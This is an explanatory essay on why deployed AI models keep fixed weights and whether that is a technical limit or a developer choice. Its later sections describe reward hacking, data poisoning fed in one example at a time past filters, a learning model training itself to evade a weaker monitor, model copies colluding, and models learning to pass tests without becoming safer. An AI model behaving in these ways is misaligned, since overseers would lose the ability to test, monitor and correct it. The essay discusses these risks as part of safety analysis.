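# Why deployed AI models do not keep learning: technical obstacle or developers' choice

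## What it means that a deployed model's weights are frozen

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn before they are released. A developer trains a model, fixes it in its final state, tests it and releases it. The millions of conversations it then has with users do not change it. The alternative, called continual learning, is to change a model repeatedly from new experience while preserving what it learned before. Researchers disagree about why so few deployed models work that way. Some think nobody yet knows how to do it reliably, others that developers withhold it to keep control of what they release, and others that cheaper tools work well enough.

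### Weights, training and answering

A neural network, the kind of program underneath these models, is a very long calculation. Text enters it as numbers. The network multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The final layer produces a probability for each possible next word. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example with three inputs (2, −1 and 3) and three weights (−1.3, 0.6 and 0.4), where the weighted sum is 2 × (−1.3) + (−1) × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = −2.0. A large model does this with billions of weights, and what it has learned about grammar or chemistry is spread across them. As Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains, models do not store text like a database.

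A training step changes the weights. Suppose the right output in the toy case was −1.0. The training program runs the calculation forwards, gets −2.0, and computes the loss, a measure of the error (here the square of the difference, so 1). It then works backwards through the network, a process called backpropagation, to find which direction of change in each weight would shrink the loss and how strongly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the three weights become −1.26, 0.58 and 0.46, the output moves to −1.72, and the loss falls to about 0.52. Training a large model means repeating this step an enormous number of times.

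Answering a question uses only the forward pass. There is no right answer to compare the output with, so the software computes no loss, runs no backward pass, and leaves the weights unchanged. If the user types "that's wrong", those words enter the network as more input, not as a training target. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Updating them during use is technically possible. The blogger Goedecke points out in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that a developer could keep running new user input through its existing training pipeline. He thinks the hard part is getting those updates to improve the model without a person supervising them.

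That pipeline begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Later stages include safety training, which makes the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Much of the later work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. A persistent weakness of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted the score to measure. Training is on-policy when the model trains on outputs it has just produced, rather than on text from people or another model. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and releases one of them as the product.

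### One correction, four routes

Suppose a programmer's coding assistant finished training in January. In March, the makers of a popular software library renamed a function, but the assistant still uses the old name, so the programmer types in the new one. What happens to her correction depends on where the software puts it.

Her correction goes first into the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, which includes her questions, the replies so far and any files she has attached. The model takes all of that text as input for each further reply, so the assistant now gets the name right. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 25 novels. But a new conversation starts with an empty window, so the assistant uses the old name again. The transcript stays in her account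 until she deletes it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a deleted chat disappears from her history at once and from the company's storage within 30 days. OpenAI offers temporary chats, which create no stored notes and are not used for training unless the user saves them.

A stored note lasts longer. The software writes the new function name into a database and adds it to the text of a later conversation when it seems relevant. Memory of this kind, whether it uses notes or stored documents, puts text back into the context window and does not change the weights. In ChatGPT, a saved note remains until the user deletes it, even if she deletes the chat it came from. To remove the information, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, she would have to delete the note, the chat, and any file or connected app that holds the same information, and the company may keep logs of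 deleted notes for up to 30 days. The note is available only to her account. OpenAI does not let users share memories even within one company's workspace, though the workspace's owner can delete everyone's by switching the feature off.

That restriction comes from the product. A note is written in plain language, so in principle any model can read it. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from The Memory Company, paired frozen models with an outside store of written rules drawn from feedback and corrections. As the store filled, success rates rose for both the open model Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, while the same models without the store stayed flat. The firm also had each model read the rules the other had gathered. The company has a memory product to promote and so has an interest in reporting these gains, but the mechanism is easy to understand.

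The third route is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). One layer of a model may hold a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA keeps that table fixed and trains two much thinner ones, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000 numbers. Multiplying these two gives a full-sized table of adjustments, which the network adds to the original. Transformer compares the storage for one adapter to that of a short phone video, and notes that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune Gemini models this way.

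If the programmer's employer trains an adapter on its own code and its staff's corrections, her correction applies for every colleague whose requests run through the adapter, and for no one outside the company. She can no longer delete it herself. Whoever runs the adapter can detach it and recover the original model exactly, but removing a single correction would require retraining the adapter without it. As Goedecke notes, the adapter also might not fit a successor model with a different architecture.

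Finally, if she has given permission, the developer may add her chat to the training data for a future model. Anthropic first detaches such chats from the user's identity and may then keep them in its training pipelines for up to five years. Her correction is one remark among a vast number and may well have no effect on the new model, but any effect it does have will reach every user of that model for as long as it is in service. If she deletes the chat in time, it stays out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove it from training runs already in progress or from models already trained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that an operator can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

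So the further the correction travels, the more people it reaches and the harder it is to take back. A correction can also pass from one route to another. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, so a private note can become training data for a later model that everyone uses.

### What "learning after deployment" leaves open

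People use "continual learning" to mean very different things. Gradient Flow's newsletter piece *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups with continual learning at the core of their business, but its definition includes memory and revised instructions as well as changes to the weights. Even if the term covers only changes to the weights, there are still three decisions to make.

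One question is whose weights would change. If all users share one set, every correction reaches all of them, whether it is good or bad. Bad corrections include deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants training data to give the model a harmful or hidden behaviour. Giving each customer separate weights, with adapters as the least expensive method, limits the damage to that customer but makes the developer responsible for thousands of slightly different models.

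Updates can also be gated or ungated. A gated update reaches users only after the new checkpoint has passed tests, while an ungated update takes effect during use, without being tested first. Under ungated updating, the model that people use in month six has not been tested in that form, and its accumulated difference from the tested checkpoint is called drift. Drift can occur without an attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. In its example, most people who push back on a refusal turn out to have honest reasons, so over thousands of exchanges the assistant refuses less and less.

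The interval between updates also varies. Ordinary releases come months apart, but Cursor, which makes programming software, has produced a new checkpoint from user interactions every five hours. At the fastest extreme, *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, studies fine-tuning a language model's weights during use, which it describes as "memory in weights". The interval limits how much testing can be done before each update is released, because a test that takes a week cannot be used to screen hourly updates.

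"Frozen" and "continually learning" look like the ends of a scale. At one end is a downloaded model file that nobody will ever alter. A commercial chatbot is some way along, because each version is frozen but the product changes over a year, partly in response to its users. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI trains its current model in the background all the time and cuts new versions from it, which he is willing to call continual learning "in one sense". Frequent gated checkpoints come next. Designs such as Google's Titans are further along. As Transformer describes it, Titans pairs a frozen core with a small module that updates its own weights in real time. At the far end, the whole model changes with each interaction and nobody checks the result. Even Google's definition of a "dynamic" model is a matter of degree, since it describes a model that its makers retrain "frequently (maybe even continuously)".

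Some methods do not fit on this line, because changing the weights and learning something lasting can come apart. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight methods on one small open model, includes a technique that alters weights for each input and then resets them, so that nothing carries over. It also includes one that leaves the weights alone and carries forward a written playbook. To compare them, the paper writes every method in the same form:

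θₖ = Uₖ(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

Here θₖ₋₁ is the state of the system before stage k, Dₖ is the new training data, and Uₖ is the update, which may change weights, rewrite a prompt, write to memory or do nothing. The methods differ in which part of θ carries over to the next stage.

When a model retains what it learns by changing its weights, it can lose earlier abilities as it trains on something new. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because old and new abilities share the same weights. Researchers measure it by testing a model on a task just after it has learned that task and again after it has learned later ones, then taking the difference between the scores. Several methods reduce the loss.

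### Telling an obstacle from a choice

Today's frozen models are consistent with both explanations, that developers can't make continual learning work and that they choose not to use it. The difference would show only if a method worked, which has not happened yet. Developers held back by a technical obstacle would then switch continual learning on, while developers who froze their models by choice would leave it off or restrict it, for instance to gated updates or to adapters for a few customers.

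Much depends on what "worked" means. If it covers everything anyone could want, including intact safety training and immunity to poisoning, developers have almost no reason left to refuse, and the obstacle side wins by definition. It is fairer to say that a method works if the model learns from use and keeps its earlier abilities, at a price the developer can afford. Developers who reject such a method because they cannot vouch for the changed model are making a choice, perhaps a very sensible one. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a reason of this kind, arguing that learning in deployment is limited mainly by "loss of certification", since every test report and sign-off refers to one particular set of weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) instead attributes the prevalence of frozen models to the cost and complexity of continual updates, which is an obstacle. Developers who leave the weights alone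 because notes do the job more cheaply are also making a choice, but mainly to save money rather than to keep control.

Nobody can run an experiment that would settle the question, so the evidence has to come from narrow jobs where some method already works, and from what developers did about it. A missing product is weaker evidence than it seems, because its absence can't show whether the method doesn't work or companies have another reason not to sell it. Goedecke reasons that if training a model on a customer's code reliably taught it that code, the big coding companies would all be selling the service, and they are not, which points to a technical obstacle. But he also thinks that AI companies could not keep their models safe if many customers each trained their own, which would keep the same product off the market even if it worked.

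The answer may also differ between kinds of update. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers from six American universities gave a model of 27 billion weights access to those weights, along with graded practice problems and a workspace for testing edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The work covers one model family, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The researchers describe the separation between training and use as a technical obstacle, "a limit of our tools", but they also want a person to approve every model the process produces. A developer could likewise be eager for a method that makes nightly updates worthwhile when each is checked before release, yet have no intention of allowing unchecked updates under any method.

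## The case that freezing is an unsolved technical problem

People who think the obstacle is technical often compare a model with a new employee. She may be slow in her first week, but she learns from what goes wrong and is much more useful six months later. A frozen model is no better at a firm's work on its hundredth day than on its first, except for what it gains from notes someone has written for it. On this view, developers would gladly sell a model that improved as she does, but they have not worked out how to build one.

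### Models that do not improve at their jobs

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote a widely read version of the argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He spent over a hundred hours on language-model tools to tidy his show's transcripts, pick out clips to post and help draft essays. He rates the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which he finds impressive, but they stay at 5. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things for themselves about what his audience liked, so he still pays a person to do the transcripts.

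Users can write a model better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching children the saxophone through written notes. A child tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next child reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel does see models learn within a single session. After he has rewritten a few bad paragraphs, the model's suggestions for the next one improve, but that improvement is lost when the session ends.

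Developers can train a model further with reinforcement learning, but someone must build practice problems and a way to score them for each small part of a job, which Patel's editors did not need. He allows that a smarter model might one day create its own exercises from a user's general remarks, but in June 2025 he thought this sounded very hard and saw "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning" to current models.

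Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed part of this in a reply to the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thinks people also learn on the job by something like reinforcement, noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do, particularly when training rewards them for whatever they approve, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also suspects that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast chores, and that nobody has packaged it as an easy feature. If he is right, developers could fix some of what frustrated Patel with existing methods.

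In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of firms that AI companies pay to build environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argues that this practice would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. He also recounts a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel thought this missed the difficulty, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has a different small task tomorrow, so building a training run for each would cost more than it saved.

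One objection is that teaching a skill once, before release, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

### Sutskever's diagnosis

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the cause lies in how models learn in the first place. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry over less of what they have learned to situations unlike their training. He gave the example of programming with a chatbot. The user points out a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second. When the user points out the second, the model brings back the first.

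Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate more, and train on all of them.

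Sutskever concludes that people may have a better method of learning than models do. He grants that evolution may have given people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He thinks part of the human method is a sense of how well a task is going before it is finished. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that she is driving badly, and after about ten hours she can manage. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until something scores the end result. A value function, which estimates progress along the way, would supply some of the self-judgement that Greenblatt finds weak in models.

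Sutskever told Patel that he thinks the problem can be solved, and he takes the existence of people as proof. The one other obstacle he mentions is that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. He said he has opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances prevent him from discussing them, so outsiders cannot assess his solution, if he has one. His company's plans depend on solving the problem, because he imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and ignorant, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor after deployment. That gives him a commercial interest in the idea that current methods fall short, although he would have had little reason to found such a company if he thought his former colleagues already knew how to do this.

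### Easy to change, hard to improve

Patel and Sutskever describe a gap between models and people but don't identify the step at which an attempt to close it would fail. Goedecke is more specific. He argues that changing the weights of a running model is easy, but making the changes improve it without supervision is hard, because training needs constant attention. Engineers abandon directions that aren't working and rescue runs that have got stuck. Luck also matters, since training the "same" model a hundred times on similar data produces a hundred models with different abilities. A laboratory can pick the best of them, but it has no such choice when a model updates itself during use. Goedecke expects that such a model, left alone, would probably end up worse than it started.

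Recent attempts to automate the job give him some support. When researchers let a model edit its own weights, its gain on maths problems came from the best of eight sessions reported under the more successful of two procedures, according to The Rio Times. In the other seven sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times, gained 4.0 percentage points once, and made an edit with no significant effect once. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. A model answering the public's questions usually lacks the graded practice problems that this one had. Because every session started from the original weights, the experiment did not test whether one improvement could build on another, as continual learning requires.

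The Rio Times also reports that researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Automatic editing worked here, but a much stronger model supervised it. The developer of the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as a supervisor.

Goedecke's main practical evidence comes from fine-tuning models on code. He recalls that in 2023 everyone expected programmers to do this with their own repositories (a repository is a project's full collection of code). He says the idea faded because the training did not teach models how the repository worked. If deliberate training fails, he sees little hope for automatic training.

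This evidence is thin. His source is one discussion thread on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He says, correctly, that companies rarely publish their failed attempts, but without those accounts his readers can't tell how often the method fails, or on what size of model. He also cites the fact that the big coding companies don't sell such a service, but this is circular, because he explains the missing service by the method's failure. He offers three guesses about the cause. One repository may be too little data to shift a large model, LoRA adapters may not change the model deeply enough, or the code may need to be included much earlier in training. These would need different remedies. If adapters are the problem, a developer could pay more to train all the weights, but if the code has to be included earlier, the customer would need a new model.

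It also matters what the model trains on. Programmers learn a repository by trying something, seeing it fail and finding out why, and reading the code from end to end is a poor imitation of that. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, sells something closer to learning through work. Its customers take an open model, connect Trajectory's platform to the software they use at work, and retrain the model on feedback about its results. Inc. Russia names Harvey and Rogo as customers and says they use the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. A list of customers doesn't measure how much the models improved, but Trajectory's approach makes Goedecke's claim look narrower than he suggests. He may well be right that feeding a model a company's files does not make it an expert on the company, but that is little evidence about training on corrections.

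### What the missing product shows

Much of this case rests on an inference from commercial incentives. A model that learned on the job would be enormously valuable, and AI companies release valuable products quickly. None of them sells such a model, so presumably none of them can make one.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Patel notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, argues that continual learning would also discourage customers from switching. Today's models are largely interchangeable, but a customer who had spent months teaching one would have to start from scratch with a competitor's. Sutskever expects "a strong force" to deploy fast learners throughout the economy unless regulation prevents it. Patel thinks companies are in such a hurry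 that we should see "a broken early version of continual learning" long before a good one.

The usual reply is that liability and safety costs could exceed the revenue. A scandal over a model that had learned something terrible from its users could also damage a large AI company's existing business. Goedecke, who thinks the obstacle is technical, takes this danger seriously too. An attacker could plant a harmful behaviour in a model's weights and wait, perhaps for months, until someone gave that model access to payments.

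Companies do sometimes give up sales for reasons of this kind, so the simple version of the incentives argument, in which a company sells whatever it can build, is false. In autumn 2026 OpenAI pulled what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures (failures to behave as its developer intended), according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #188*. But OpenAI offered customers a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the meantime, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. That delay was public and lasted only weeks. To withhold continual learning, several rival companies would have had to keep a working method secret for much longer. Patel observes that breakthroughs tend to spread between AI companies, and he suspects that they spread through staff moves, rumours and reverse engineering.

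Startups have little existing business to lose, so if automatic learning worked well, one of those that Gradient Flow counted could add it to an open model and sell the result. Trajectory, a firm of 18 people, keeps people in charge of the retraining instead. Its founders say they do so because unsupervised self-improvement could be dangerous, so even at a firm this small it is difficult to separate technical limits from choice.

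What companies do in private is better evidence, because liability to customers hardly matters there. A laboratory that had a model that learned as people do, but thought it too risky to sell, could still let it learn Excel in-house, freeze it, test it and release the frozen version. It would have much less need to pay outside firms to build Excel practice environments, yet according to Patel, the laboratories rely on them. Greenblatt's figures also suggest that the laboratories have no such model. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, over 3,000 times as many. A company whose models learned as efficiently as people, using a similar amount of computing per example, would almost immediately have AI far beyond human ability.

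Both arguments are persuasive about human-level learning, but they apply much less to modest methods, such as one that makes a model slightly better at one customer's work each week. Such methods may be missing from products because no company has made them a priority. Greenblatt guesses that companies have not pursued them much because they can find easier gains elsewhere, and because models usually fail at a task for some other reason, such as getting confused halfway through.

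### Forecasts and the end of 2026

Researchers who consider the problem unsolved disagree widely about when it will be solved. In June 2025 Patel put even odds on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. A commenter who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027* gave the same odds for the end of 2028, expecting AI to be speeding up AI research by then. In the commenter's summary of that scenario at the Dwarkesh Podcast, developers add a fine-tuning run every week and then every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work, until something more elegant replaces these runs. Sutskever expects systems that learn like people in five to twenty years, according to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*.

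Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the No Priors podcast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. Transformer reports that some people online wondered whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers did not.

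By early December 2026, the public had seen no sign of a deployed general-purpose model that keeps learning from its users, though the big developers had released many models that autumn. Zvi's *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon among November's releases, and in December Zvi's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. None of these appears to change its weights while people use it. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) described the models that businesses use as needing the same guidance repeatedly, like new employees. Companies don't disclose everything about how they run their products, so one may have deployed a model that keeps learning without announcing it, but it would have reason to advertise a general-purpose model that did so.

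Douglas's forecast therefore looks wrong, at least about products. "Satisfying" is a loose word, though, and he might count a method that Anthropic has but does not sell. Either way, he was publicly looking forward to a solution, which is some evidence against the view that people inside the laboratories would rather not have one.

Patel's prediction of December 2025 was more cautious and has been somewhat more accurate. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that would count as progress, but he thought human-level learning would take another 5 to 10 years. He had in mind the history of in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers have been improving since. Trajectory describes its platform as continual learning, but the large laboratories, which Patel presumably meant, seem to have put nothing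 comparable on sale.

Sutskever's company, SSI, may be an exception. In late August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI was about to launch its first model, and that the model's weights could apparently update in real time while it read a document. The report relied on an investor's remarks about the launch date and on unnamed experts. A researcher in Toronto had written on X that a model from an unnamed company knew everything he had written in 15 years, but a model with frozen weights could give the same impression if it had a very long context window or a good store of documents. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report from the same day, also traces the excitement to a commentator's claim that a laboratory outside the top rank had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The commentator called his own information unverified.

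Specialists have been cautious about the published research too. In Google's Nested Learning, announced in November 2025, some layers of a network update quickly while others change slowly to preserve older knowledge. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, told an investor that this might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a real solution would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving, both of which people still do. The roboticist Chris Paxton pointed out that the test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, while estimates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro run to a trillion. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful, putting the field "three or four or five" big papers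 away from a solution.

Some researchers now question which obstacle matters. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, agrees that continual learning is widely seen as one of the largest gaps between people and AI, but thinks the field worked on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said on a podcast from Sequoia Capital, an investor in this area, that he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas he and his colleague Khurram Javed have developed (*Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*). Nobody has yet shown these ideas working in one of the largest commercial models.

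Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor and former chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, departs further from the technical view. He told Tech.eu that models fail to learn from a company's experience mainly because of how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily because of a fundamental limit of the architecture. His startup, Devotion AI Labs, leaves the large model unchanged and adds a separate one that keeps learning how a firm works and improves each prompt before passing it on. He too therefore has a product that depends on his diagnosis.

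## The case that freezing is a choice made for control

Girolami's view that models fail to learn mainly because of how people design and deploy them doesn't explain why people deploy them that way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a reason in a February 2026 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked how far anyone could rely on a model's good behaviour once millions of copies were at work and dealing with each other, especially if they later learned as they went. Amodei replied that they don't learn as they go at present, and that companies deploy agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with fixed weights. Plenty can go wrong because these agents meet an enormous variety of situations, he said, but it is the same agent every time, so its alignment is "a constant thing". He said this had made the problem easier so far.

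Amodei expected continual learning to bring a new set of alignment problems. He doubted that AI needs it, though he said nobody knows yet, and suggested that doing without it might be one way to make AI safe. He connected this idea with international treaties in which countries might agree to pursue one path in AI and not another. He was sceptical of such treaties but thought that one of this kind, at least, did not seem "dead on arrival".

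These remarks describe an advantage of fixed weights and a possible future policy. Amodei did not say that Anthropic fixes its models' weights for this reason, and six months earlier he had called continual learning a problem that might be easier than it seems. Anyone who thinks developers freeze models for control has to show that freezing gives developers something they want and, which is much harder, that they would keep freezing models even if continual learning worked. They might want to control the model's safety, the quality and version of what customers are running, or the business built on it.

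### Testing the model that people will use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the current process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. User feedback may go into a later version, but the developer trains that version separately and takes it through the same steps.

Suppose a developer sends a new model to a national AI security institute for testing. In one test, experts make increasingly sophisticated requests to find out whether the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The institute writes a report, and the developer releases the model. The report is accurate about the released model because its weights are the same as those the institute tested. If the model learned from its users, its weights would change, and the report would soon describe a model that was no longer in use.

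This can happen even if the model's safety training stays intact. In one of the Oxford initiative's examples, a coding assistant learns from security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities for honest reasons. After six months it knows more about breaking into computers than it did when evaluators tested it. It may refuse the same requests as before, but the finding that it had little ability in this area is out of date.

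The developer could test the model again after each change, but that would be expensive. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk at the CoLLAS conference on lifelong learning, Stephanie Chan (2025) gives the example of the model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. The testing behind it includes fixed benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Chan considers current testing methods too expensive to run continually, and she says the same of the reinforcement learning that developers use for alignment.

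Chan asked her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In her other scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Experts could not examine each version, so a developer would have to rely on automated tests or test only a sample.

Frequent tests would also become less reliable, because a model that learns from everything it encounters would learn from the tests too. Chan and the Oxford initiative both warn that such a model may get better at passing tests without becoming any safer. An evaluator can repeat a test on a frozen model without the model learning from it.

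Freezing a model does not ensure that its tests are good. As Amodei acknowledged, a frozen model can still misbehave in a situation that no evaluator thought of. The Oxford initiative also remarks in passing that developers don't much care what an institute's report says and that an institute will avoid displeasing them. If that is true, keeping such reports accurate is a weak motive for freezing a model. Developers may take their own findings more seriously. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures.

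### Having the last move

Safety training also benefits from coming last. If developers then freeze the weights, no later training can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "last-mover advantage".

During that final stage, the developer decides what the model learns from. The developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. A model that kept learning after deployment might do most of that learning from tasks that nobody had chosen with safety in mind. A salesman who works on commission may become more manipulative without deciding to, and the LessWrong post suggests that a model rewarded for results could change in a similar way.

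Freezing the weights also protects a developer's earlier decisions. Some developers, for example, filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text. A user can still paste that material into a frozen model's context window, but the model can combine only a limited amount of it there. A model whose weights kept changing could learn the filtered material a little at a time.

Continual learning would also make it harder to monitor a model during use. A developer that does not fully trust a powerful model can have a weaker, more trusted model check its work. If the powerful model learned from the weaker model's scores, every score would help train it to evade this monitor. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends separating monitoring from training and fixing the monitor's weights so that people can keep trusting it. Even a company that let its main model learn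 would therefore have a reason to freeze the monitor.

The company could instead use a second copy of the powerful model as the monitor. But if the two copies shared what they had learned, they might find a way to collude, and if they did not share it, the monitor would lack what the monitored model had learned.

Developers could also ensure that safety training comes last without freezing a model permanently. The LessWrong post describes a possible routine in which a model learns during the day and then gets a little training in its character and values before going back into service. Safety training would then come last until the next day's learning began. Freezing is simpler because the developer has to do the final safety training only once for each version.

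Developers have already given up part of this advantage by selling memory features. A model with months of notes may behave differently from the one that evaluators tested without any. Evaluators could invent the same quantity of notes, but they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Still, notes are text, so people can read and delete them. Developers roughly allow the changes they can read and withhold those they can't, as we would expect if they cared mainly about control. But notes are also easier to build than a model that learns reliably, so we would expect the same pattern even if developers cared nothing for control.

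### Versions, contracts and customers

Even a developer with no interest in safety would want to know which model it was selling. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a name such as GPT-4-0613 clearly identifies one particular model. If a model learns from each conversation, it is unclear when, if ever, it becomes a new version. When it causes harm, investigators have to work out whether the fault came from the original training, later learning, or a combination of the two.

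A model that keeps changing can also cause everyday problems for customers. Suppose an insurer builds a claims system on a model and checks it carefully before putting it to use. If the model changes overnight, the system may misread a form that it handled correctly the day before. The supplier can't reproduce the fault or restore the old model unless it has kept the earlier weights. With frozen versions, the insurer can also test a new model before moving to it.

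The wish for stable versions justifies holding back updates that haven't been checked, but not avoiding updates altogether. A supplier could save and test a checkpoint every night, give each one a name, and let customers stay on an old one. Cursor produces checkpoints every five hours, so named versions can come very close together. The wish for stability therefore helps explain why models don't change in the middle of a working day, but not why a general-purpose model goes for months without learning from its users.

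Commercial control depends largely on who holds what the model has learned. Devotion AI Labs, Girolami's company, told Tech.eu that its product runs inside a customer's own systems and works with both proprietary and open models, which should make it easier for the customer to change model suppliers. A large model's developer would presumably rather have its own model learn about the customer, because that would make it harder for the customer to leave. So developers who want to keep customers have a reason to offer continual learning.

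Weights can also stay fixed partly because customers want control of their data, even when the developer might prefer to train on it. Anthropic's terms for schools forbid it to train models on customer content, although it may use any feedback that a school chooses to give. Letting a model shared by all its customers learn from a school's conversations would therefore break the contract, however good the learning method became.

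### What developers let customers change

Chan treats fine-tuning as a weak form of continual learning, and Google already sells it to customers for Gemini, so at least one developer accepts some changes to a model it has already examined. This also counts against Goedecke's belief that AI companies could not keep their models safe if many customers trained their own, since Google evidently thinks the risk is manageable, or at least worth taking.

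These services preserve a good deal of control for the provider. The customer submits a set of examples before training begins. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, current services pass the entire dataset through filters at once, so a provider can reject the job before any weights have changed. If the changes are in an adapter, the provider can also detach them later. Once training is over, the customer has another frozen model.

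If a model learned continuously, the provider could not inspect the whole dataset before training. An attacker could feed the model harmful examples one at a time among ordinary conversations, and a filter that checked each example separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. If developers sell tuning on a dataset they can inspect but do not offer learning from a stream of conversations, that fits the control explanation well.

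But a filter that looks for harmful examples would miss some data that can weaken a model's safety training. Chan quotes a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can have this effect. A provider that doesn't also test every tuned model is accepting unchecked changes in behaviour in return for the customer's business. For at least some products, then, developers are willing to give up some control over safety.

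OpenAI gave up far more control when it released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Chan credits Jack Morris with turning it back into something like a base model, one that has had only pretraining, by training it on a small collection of web text. OpenAI does not release the weights of its strongest models. Those models could do more harm if misused, but they also earn more money, so we can't tell from this difference whether safety or commerce matters more to the company.

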